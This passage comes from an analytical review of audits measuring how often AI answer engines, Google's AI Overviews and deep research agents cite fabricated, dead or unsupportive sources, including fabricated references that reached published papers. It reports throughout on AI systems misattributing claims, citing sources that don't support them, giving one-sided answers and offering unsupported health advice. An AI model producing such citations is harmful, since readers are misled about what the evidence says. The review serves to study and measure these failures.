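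### Differences between fields

The second collection, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues asked three newer models with search these questions and checked 168,021 addresses. Overall, 8.2 percent were non-resolving, with rates of 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's rate depends on how 15,273 Reddit addresses are counted, which were hard to check because Reddit limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues counted them as live after opening some by hand. Excluding them raises GPT-5.1's rate to 10.4 percent.

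The rate varied by field, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude's rate varied more, from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine, where GPT-5.1's rate was 7.1 percent and Gemini's was 5.3 percent.

These rates combine fabricated and stale addresses, which Rao and colleagues did not report separately for ExpertQA, so they can't be read as rates of fabrication. The researchers also took the addresses from the companies' records of what each search returned, not from the written answers, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 had 46 addresses per question. A search engine mostly returns pages that existed when it indexed them. The differences between fields may therefore mainly reflect where web pages disappear fastest or where search indexes are most out of date, and the pattern might be different in the finished answers.

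### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references have also appeared in documents that people submit under their own names, including court filings and research papers. They are hard to count in papers because they are so rare there that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

Shi and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2 and their own system detect fake references. They made 2,500 fakes by changing the title, authors or other details of real references, and collected another 467 from actual manuscripts. Their definition of "fake" is broad and includes a real paper cited with the wrong authors. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references that accompanied the artificial fakes. On the messier references from manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889 genuine ones (48 percent) and missed 101 of the 467 fakes. Shi and colleagues' system caught 95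 percent of the manuscript fakes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine references. Even at those rates, if 1 percent of the references in a set of papers were fake, about five out of six of the references it flagged would be genuine.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate the overall rate of made-up references instead of classifying each reference. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and searched for each title in large scholarly databases. They used a model to remove entries that weren't academic works, and found some titles missing from the databases through Google Scholar. The share of references still unmatched was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the baseline produced by typing errors and obscure sources, and attribute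 the later excess to language models.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science, law and the humanities. The estimated total for 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many good ones.

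The method assumes that the unmatched share would have stayed flat without language models. It could have risen anyway because recent papers cite recent work, which databases may not yet have indexed, though the Google Scholar search should have found much of that work. Fields whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports attributing the rise to language models.

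In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted 741,656 references from the 17,842 papers at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 references with no close title match, spread over 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked by hand. In 295 of these papers, they found a reference that matched no work they could find or had at least two key details wrong. Of the 295, 20 were from 2024 (0.28 percent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, 3.7 percent of papers had such a reference.

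This count is a lower bound on papers with such references because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. It can't give a rate per reference because the researchers stopped checking a paper once they found one bad reference. They also caution that an author may have copied a bad reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model.

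In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used software to check 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. The software flagged 464 because the listed authors didn't match the title or no matching title was found, and the researchers searched for each of these by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no such work and some of its details were demonstrably false. At the field's Technical Symposium, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3 percent of papers. Because the 464 references were selected for looking wrong, the share of them confirmed as hallucinated is not a fabrication rate.

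Reported figures are higher for papers that reviewers had not yet accepted. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a report that 60 of 300 papers sampled from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had at least one AI hallucination. It also cites a scan by the detection company GPTZero that found over 100 fabricated citations in papers published at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. GPTZero's detector wrongly flagged 47 percent of the genuine references in Shi and colleagues' manuscript test, so its flags would need checking by hand.

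None of these figures is an error rate for a model. A fabricated reference reaches a paper only if an author takes references from a model, the model fabricates one, and the author leaves it in. Roughly, then,

fabricated share in papers = share of references that models supplied × share of those that models fabricated × share of fabrications that authors left in

The share of fabricated references in papers doesn't show how often models fabricate them, because it also depends on how many references models supply and how many fabrications authors remove. If models supplied 10 percent of the references on arXiv and fabricated 20 percent of those, and authors removed four out of five fabrications, the fabricated share would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, close to what Zhao and colleagues found. It would also be 0.4 percent if models supplied 40 percent of the references and fabricated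 1 percent of those, and authors removed none. The tenfold rise at the language-processing conferences could likewise come from more authors using models, or from authors checking less, even if models fabricated references less often in 2025 than in 2024.

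## How often do answer engines' sources support what they say?

Most of the links in answer engines' responses work, but auditors disagree widely about how often the linked pages support the sentences that cite them. In 2026, two groups examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. One found support for 89 percent of the claims it checked, and the other for 47 percent. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in method, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how each group measured support.

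### Four engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Their 1,450 queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, how-to searches, debate topics and essay questions from an entrance exam at All Souls College, Oxford. Checking the citations took 34 human raters. The overall averages hide large differences between engines:

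| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Recall averaged 51.5 percent across the four engines, but 65 percent without YouChat. YouChat had a recall of 11 percent and a precision of 64 percent, which implies that it left most sentences without any citation.

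Citation recall averaged 63.4 percent on Google searches that Wikipedia could answer in a few words, and 44.3 percent on the All Souls essay questions. Citation precision varied less, from 77.4 percent on the searches to 67.8 percent on the essay questions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have worse citations. They report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness score, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest usefulness score. Raters scored usefulness from the text alone, before they saw any citations.

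That claim is too strong for the data. The four pairs of averages in the table are enough to reproduce the correlation, so it compares four products rather than thousands of answers. The usefulness scores differ by at most 0.28 points. The correlation for recall is −0.53, which could easily be due to chance with only four engines.

Even so, Liu and colleagues' explanation is plausible. They suspect that engines copy text from their sources. A page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it gave two statements about biological evolution that were fully supported by their citations but didn't answer the question. YouChat produced a sensible paragraph on the topic with no citations. Liu and colleagues expect that a better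 engine could be both useful and well cited.

### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, presented in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). An early version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes how it creates medical questions and then scores how well language models' sources support the statements in their answers. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the results.

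This range is a share of whole responses, and a single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail, so it is not comparable to a per-sentence rate such as citation recall. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, misquote it as a share of statements, which would be a much worse result.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that in the SourceCheckup results, sources did not always fully support the answers that cited them, even when the links were valid and a retrieval-augmented model had searched the web.

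### Can an engine identify a news article?

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The testers took random news articles and asked each tool to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address (*Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*, The Decoder). The tools got more than 60 percent of the queries wrong. They also rarely indicated uncertainty (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*).

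The Tow Center measured whether a tool could identify a quoted article, not whether sources support the claims in an ordinary answer. A tool could fail to trace a passage to its publisher and still cite good pages when asked about the news, or identify every article and still misreport what it contains. The 60 percent is a rate of misattribution on a difficult task, so it is wrong to quote it as the share of AI search answers that lack support.

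In the Tow Center's test, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 also cited fabricated or broken addresses, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. Rao and colleagues found a far lower rate for Gemini with ordinary search, where 5 or 6 percent of addresses were dead. But they counted addresses, not responses, and their systems could cite any page the search returned. In the Tow Center's test, only one article was correct, so a tool that couldn't find it had to report that or produce an address anyway.

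Licensing deals did not fix this. The Decoder notes that the tools often failed even where their makers had formal agreements with the publishers.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. For the study, which the EBU carried out with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

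The EBU (2025) uses the whole response as its unit and reports in its press release that 45 percent of responses had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major accuracy issues. Sourcing problems include missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so a response that names no source can fall into the same category as one that credits a broadcaster with a false claim it never made. ASIS International reports that 81 percent of responses had some problem when less severe ones are included.

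The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 31 percent of responses overall, but Gemini accounts for a large part of that figure. Gemini had such issues in 72 percent of its responses, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25 percent. If all four gave the same number of responses, the other three averaged about 17 percent.

In an earlier round, which the BBC published in February 2025, 51 percent of responses to its questions had significant issues. That fell to 37 percent in the later study, within the year. (The 37 percent presumably covers the BBC's own share of the later responses, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45 percent.) This is one of the few cases where the same organization ran a similar test twice.

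The assessors know their own reporting well, so they are good judges of whether an assistant has misrepresented it, but they also have a stake in the outcome. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and want to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Claims that no retrieved page supports

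In September 2026, Amani and colleagues separated two problems that earlier audits had counted as one. They split answers from chat products into single claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

The citation right after a claim supported it 30 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the product and on whether the answers came from users' own chats or from the researchers' test prompts. Other citations in the same answer supported many more claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent were supported by neither the cited nor the retrieved pages.

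Readers would find more than the 15–20 percent of claims unsupported, because they never see the uncited search results. A claim that only those results support looks as unsupported to them as one that the model wrote from its parameters. Adding the lowest figures for the two groups gives roughly 29 percent of claims with no support on any cited page, and the share must be well above that for some products.

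ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 on a five-point factuality scale when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited search result did, and 2.84 when nothing did. In the second group, the model seems to have had decent evidence but failed to cite it. Fabricated links were a small part of the problem, at 1 to 2 percent of cited URLs.

People agreed with the automatic graders on 93 percent of a sample of these judgments. But Amani and colleagues graded each company's answers with one of that company's own models, to avoid passing users' chats to other companies. Differences between the products may therefore partly reflect differences between the graders. The researchers also collected the pages after the donated chats took place, so some pages may no longer have contained what the model had read.

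### AI Overviews: correct more often, supported less often

Google uses Gemini to generate AI Overviews from web pages and shows them above the ordinary search results, with links to sources. More than two billion people see them, many without having chosen to use an AI product.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a test that the Times requested from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers, so Oumi could grade whether an answer was correct separately from whether its sources supported it.

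| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 40% |

Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. In its own account of the study, Oumi puts the last figure for February at 39 percent and reports that the cited sources supported 67 percent of individual claims.

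The newspaper gives examples of both kinds of failure. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The three links led to a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A search for Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame produced an answer that there was no record of it, with a link below to the right page, which lists him.

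Oumi counts an answer as correct if it gets the requested fact right, but as fully supported only if the sources back every claim in the overview, including details nobody asked for. Neither account gives the length of the overviews, but if Gemini 3 wrote longer ones than Gemini 2, fewer would be fully supported even if the sources backed the same share of individual claims.

Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with page titles and URLs, so a claim could fail even if the next paragraph of the cited page supported it. Oumi excluded overviews with any link that didn't point to a specific passage, and neither account includes the number that remained. The automatic grader, HallOumi++, is Oumi's own product, and Oumi describes only one manual check of it, which covered 25 overviews.

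Google spokesman Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study "has serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version of the benchmark that it has fact-checked itself. Oumi answers that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on both versions. Errors in the benchmark would mostly affect the correctness figures, since whether a page supports a claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's answer key. The complaint about unrealistic searches is fair and applies to both the correctness and the support figures.

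### AI Overviews on everyday searches

Xu and colleagues address that complaint by using queries that were trending on Google. They ran 55,393 between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7 percent produced an overview. (In estimating tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, the newspaper seems to assume that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.) Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, split each overview into claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited.

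The sources supported 89.0 percent of 98,020 claims. They did not mention 7.0 percent, contradicted 2.7 percent, and disagreed with one another on 1.4 percent. For instance, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

Some of the failures came from how the researchers collected the cited pages, not from Google. Weather pages had changed by the time they were saved, so only 48 percent of claims in the climate category counted as supported. The researchers also didn't collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Other choices raised the support rate. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the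 link beside the claim led to a different page. A claim also passed if the pages supported it only in more general terms.

A check of 100 overviews found that the software had missed about 17 percent of the facts, and nobody knows how well the sources supported those. Human reviewers agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 verdicts, but they worked from the references that Grok had matched to each claim, so they could have missed evidence elsewhere.

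Xu and colleagues' support rate is 22 percentage points higher than Oumi's when measured per claim, but the two are close when measured per overview. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 41.9 percent of overviews, and 44 percent of correct answers in Oumi's February test had full support. The 41.9 percent is about twice what would be expected if unsupported claims occurred independently in overviews with 13 claims, roughly the average in the larger study, so the unsupported claims must have clustered heavily in some overviews.

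### AI Overviews on health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results. In mid-September 2026, the researchers searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google showed overviews for 96.4 percent of them. About half of the 24,060 statements in these overviews had a citation that the researchers could check, and the cited pages supported 47.1 percent of those statements.

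The automatic grader was HallOumi, the public predecessor of the one Oumi used. It was too strict, passing 54 of 100 statements when the researchers, checking by hand, judged 67 supported. Correcting for this raises the overall estimate of supported statements to 56.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45.3 to 68.6. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake. None of the cited pages gave this advice, and both the grader and the human coders marked it unsupported.

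A further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting these as failures, as Liu and colleagues did, lowers the corrected rate to about 40 percent.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of health claims, their best category, while Agnoli and colleagues found 57 percent for the same product. Agnoli and colleagues point to the simpler queries and different grader in the Xu study. Xu and colleagues examined only 74 health overviews, on whatever topics were trending, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. The rules for matching claims to pages probably matter too, since Agnoli and colleagues tested a statement against its own citations and Xu and colleagues tested it against all the pages in the overview. Google may also have changed the product between April and September.

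By the physicians' criteria, better-supported overviews were no more accurate. The correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, and overviews without sources scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with sources (40.4 against 39.2 percent of the available points). Among overviews for which a physician had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent contained such a claim.

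Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written the answers largely from its parameters, or found citations afterwards to match them, or that the web pages may have been out of date, but they can't tell these explanations apart. Measurement error is another possible explanation. The average overview with citations had about four statements that could be checked, and the grader disagreed with people on one statement in five, so the support score for any single overview was very rough. This noise would hide a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one.

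### Has support improved since 2023?

Answers have probably become more accurate, but it is unclear whether their sources support them more often, because no two of these audits used the same test. Support rates for AI Overviews alone range from 47 to 89 percent within one year, so only a very large improvement since 2023 would be detectable.

Differences in questions and methods make it hard to tell whether support has improved or worsened since 2023. Liu and colleagues found full support for 51.5 percent of sentences that year, counting uncited sentences as failures. The closest figures for 2026 are lower, at about 40 percent for AI Overviews on health and 30 to 46 percent for chat answers if only the adjacent citation counts. But the health questions were long and clinical, and the donated chats covered whatever people asked, while many of the 2023 queries were simple factual searches.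 Xu and colleagues' figure is higher, at 89 percent, but their method makes support easier to find because it splits sentences into small claims and accepts support from any cited page.

Repeated tests are better evidence, but their results conflict. The BBC found fewer significant problems in its later round, though its count combines sourcing problems with inaccuracies and other faults. Oumi found that the share of correct answers fully supported by their sources fell over four months. Rerunning the 2023 queries on current products, with human raters and the same rules, would be more informative than any comparison of the published rates.

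| Audit | What the auditors tested | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four answer engines, early 2023 | Sentences with full support; citations that support their sentence | 51.5%; 74.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Language models on medical questions, published 2025 | Responses without full support | 50–90% |
| Tow Center, in Columbia Journalism Review | Eight AI search tools, published March 2025 | Wrong identifications of a news article (not support for claims) | Over 60% |
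| EBU and BBC | Four AI assistants on news, published October 2025 | Responses with a serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews on SimpleQA questions, February 2026 | Claims with support; overviews both correct and fully supported | 67%; 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews on trending searches, March–April 2026 | Claims that any page cited in the overview supports | 89.0% |
| Amani and colleagues | Four chat products, published September 2026 | Claims that the adjacent citation supports; claims that no cited or retrieved page supports | 30–46%; at least 15–20% |
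| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health questions, September 2026 | Cited statements that their own citations support | 47.1% (56.7% after correction) |

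## Do deep research agents cite more accurately, and where do their errors begin?

Tests on the same questions have found that deep research agents do not consistently cite more accurately than answer engines, even though they read many more pages. Deep research helped with some products but not others. Many errors began after the search, when a model summarized or combined what the search had found.

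### The same questions with and without deep research

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four deep research agents and twelve models with ordinary search on 100 research questions, half in Chinese and half in English, written by specialists in 22 fields. Its citation test, FACT, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to list every statement that cites a web address and to merge entries that repeat the same fact. Software fetches each cited page, and Gemini checks whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-page pairs that pass, averaged over the questions, and a report with no citations scores zero. This is close to citation precision, because uncited statements don't lower the score of a report that has citations.

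Three of the companies had both kinds of product in the test:

| Company | Ordinary search: accuracy (supported citations per question) | Deep research: accuracy (supported citations per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.8% (33) | 81.4% (111) |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o for ordinary search) | 88.4% (5) | 78.0% (41) |
| Perplexity (Sonar Pro for ordinary search) | 78.7% (15) | 90.2% (31) |

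Deep research cited more accurately than ordinary search at Perplexity, less accurately at OpenAI and about as accurately at Google. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary search scored highest, at 94.0 percent. The agents differed from ordinary search mainly in how many citations they gave. At these accuracy rates, a report from Gemini's agent had roughly 25 unsupported citations, while an answer from GPT-4o had fewer than one.

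The grader seems to have been accurate. On 100 pairs that people also checked, it matched 96 percent of their "support" verdicts and 92 percent of their "not support" verdicts. With those error rates, a measured support rate of 78 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 80 percent. But the answers date from April and May 2025, and the products have changed since, so the scores describe earlier versions.

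*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions, with results as of late August 2025. It split each answer into statements and used GPT-5 to compare every statement with every page the answer listed, about 80,000 comparisons in all. The study used these comparisons to calculate the share of citations that are accurate and the share of relevant statements that no listed page, cited or not, supports.

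| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

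GPT-5 did far better in deep research mode than in ordinary search. You.com and Perplexity made a larger share of unsupported statements in deep research mode than in ordinary search, where the share was already 23 to 47 percent.

Some of these figures are hard to believe together. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and about six citations. If 58 percent of the citations were accurate, a report had three or four accurate ones. Yet if 97.5 percent of relevant statements had no support, only about one report in six had a supported relevant statement. The grader was told that sentences with a citation are "almost always" relevant, so the accurate citations can't all be on irrelevant statements. GPT-5's agent also scored 87.5 percent on three different measures, which may be a coincidence. Gemini's accuracy is 40.3 percent in the text but 50.3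 percent in the table.

That last discrepancy affects the main result in the abstract of the audit, which Venkit and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80 percent, and the lower end holds for the deep research agents only if the 40.3 figure is right. Agreement between GPT-5 and people on support was also moderate, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes probably holds despite these problems, but the exact rates for the other agents may not.

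### One-sided answers to contested questions

Of the 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about public controversies. Venkit and colleagues used versions that lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for each side. Even the best agent, GPT-5's, gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions.

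In one pair of examples, the researchers asked GPT-5's agent why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not. It argued for a ban in the first report and against one in the second. Asking only for reasons against a ban invites a one-sided answer, but a single opposing sentence is enough to pass the test, and a user who phrases a question this way may not know that there is another side.

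Citation checks don't detect this one-sidedness, just as they can miss smoothing. Even if every sentence in both bottled-water reports had a good source, each report would still leave out the evidence in the other. Deep research reduced one-sidedness somewhat, from 70 to 55 percent for GPT-5 and from 83 to 63 percent for Perplexity. The agents also wrote less confidently than Perplexity's ordinary search, and under 20 percent of their answers were both one-sided and strongly confident.

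### Working links, unsupported claims

The broadest comparison of models released since then is in *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026). They ran 14 models in the same research agent instead of testing the companies' own deep research products. They told each model to search to a minimum depth and cite in a set format, and drew 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of web browsing.

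Software split each report into sentences and matched them to citations, and each match went through three tests. The first used only a web request to check whether the link opened. In the other two, an automatic grader judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A claim failed the third test, the fact check, if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the grader uncertain.

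| Model | Link works | Topic matches | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
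| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checks that a few links work and lead to relevant pages still learns little about whether the claims are accurate. GPT-5.4 had almost no dead links but failed the fact check more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The three remaining models, all open-source, produced a report with valid citations for only 17 to 40 percent of questions and passed the fact check 24 to 51 percent of the time.

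Onweller and colleagues also infer a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy, because OpenAI's models cited the most and Anthropic's cited the most accurately. But they compared only three companies, so the pattern could come from any other difference in how those companies build their models.

There are several reasons to treat the fact-check rates as rough. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the grader's judgments by hand to adjust it, and they don't report how often it agreed with people. They cut each page to its first 5,000 characters for the topic test. They don't mention doing this for the fact check, but if they did, any fact that appeared only after that point would have failed. The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions per model, because the models' success rates (83.3, 93.3 and 96.7 percent, for example) fit 30 or 60 questions but not 130.

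The researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, in an office that develops commercial technology. That doesn't give them an obvious reason to favor one model over another, but it is a reason to want an outside group to repeat the test. (The paper also has a misattributed citation of its own: it credits the 11–57 percent range from Naser's audit to *CiteAudit*.)

### Does more searching make citations worse?

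Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search by capping their tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven levels from 2 to 150.

| Most tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: passes fact check | Claude Opus 4.6: passes fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
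| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and on-topic citations stayed above 92 percent throughout. The paper reports that fact-check scores fell by "approximately 42% on average", meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79 percent of its starting score, and Claude lost 22 points, or 28 percent.

GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and 21 between 100 and 150, but only 9 in between, fewer than Claude's 16. So the claim that GPT-5.4 performs much worse in long searches depends on the first and last rows, which may rest on few citations. The paper doesn't report the counts. The starting scores match 11 of 14 and 4 of 5, though larger samples could also produce them. Claude's scores at 50 and 70 calls match 30 of 49 and 29 of 47. If those are the real counts, each score has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

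The score also depends on factors other than search depth. In the main comparison, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 47.7 percent of the time. That is higher than its pass rate at any cap of 10 or more calls in this experiment.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. The fall could also come from their method of matching sentences to citations. When a passage ends with a citation, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If a longer search leads the model to write longer passages, with more of its own interpretation between citations, more sentences would fail because they were checked against a source that wasn't meant to support them. Both models did get worse as the cap rose, so longer searches probably do make this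 agent's citations less accurate, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the models rather than the matching method.

### Why the rates disagree

Two of these audits drew on the same set of questions and still arrived at 78–90 percent for four agents in 2025 and 39–77 percent for leading models in 2026. Suppose that an agent writes three sentences about velorin, the fictitious asthma tablet, with one citation at the end:

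Velorin is a promising option for moderate asthma. In a six-month trial, patients taking it had fewer severe attacks, so it could spare many patients a trip to the hospital.

The citation leads to the trial report, which covers only the attacks. FACT would probably pair the citation with the third sentence and score the passage 1 out of 1. Onweller and colleagues' software would apply the citation to all three sentences and might score the passage 1 out of 3. The software is also stricter because it tests each source alone, so a sentence that needs two sources fails against both.

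*DeepTRACE* also counts a statement as supported if the support comes from a page that the answer lists but doesn't cite for that statement, so an agent with misplaced citations can still have few unsupported statements. Venkit and colleagues left out the pages that wouldn't open, about 15 percent of the total. The systems also differ, since two of the audits tested finished products and one tested models inside a shared agent.

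In the extreme case, an agent hardly cites at all. *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark, tested three open-source agents on three collections of questions and combined the scores. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.78 for citation integrity and Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.03, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to a particular source. Yet Smolagents scored 58.15 for factuality, the highest of the three. A report can therefore score near zero on citations and still be reasonably accurate, but a reader has no practical way to check it.

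Scoring one agent in two ways gives the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, ran Nvidia's AI-Q on the 50 English questions and found citation precision of 87.6 percent and citation recall of 64.5 percent. The precision would be among FACT's high scores, while the recall would be in the middle of the later audit's scores.

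### Inside a deep research agent

The main aim of Hirsch and colleagues was to find out where the unsupported sentences come from. A deep research system is usually several agents, each a model with its own instructions, that pass text to one another. They studied three open-source systems that ranked first, second and third on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These share three roles:

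- A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns into summaries or word-for-word snippets.
- A researcher writes notes with citations from the searcher's output.
- An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report from the notes.

AI-Q also has a planner that drafts an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the chapters. The orchestrator may receive only a note about a summary of the original pages, and a fact or its citation can get lost at each step.

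An ordinary audit compares the final report with the sources, so it can show that a sentence lacks support but not which agent introduced the error. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with the input it received. They assume that the input is correct, so an agent isn't at fault for repeating a mistake in it. They define four types of error. To see how they differ, suppose the orchestrator has three notes about velorin: one on severe attacks, citing Okafor and Lind's trial; one on sleep, citing a separate sleep study; and one on the price, with no citation.

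| Sentence the orchestrator writes | Citation it gives | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| Velorin reduces deaths from asthma. | Okafor and Lind | Hallucination: no note supports it |
| Velorin costs $40 a month. | Okafor and Lind | Uncited input reliance: only the uncited note supports it |
| Patients on velorin had fewer severe attacks. | None | Uncited output: the orchestrator dropped the citation |
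| Patients on velorin had fewer severe attacks and slept better. | Okafor and Lind | Insufficient citations: the sleep study is missing |

The test that assigns these labels runs on one sentence at a time, with GPT-5 mini as the grader:

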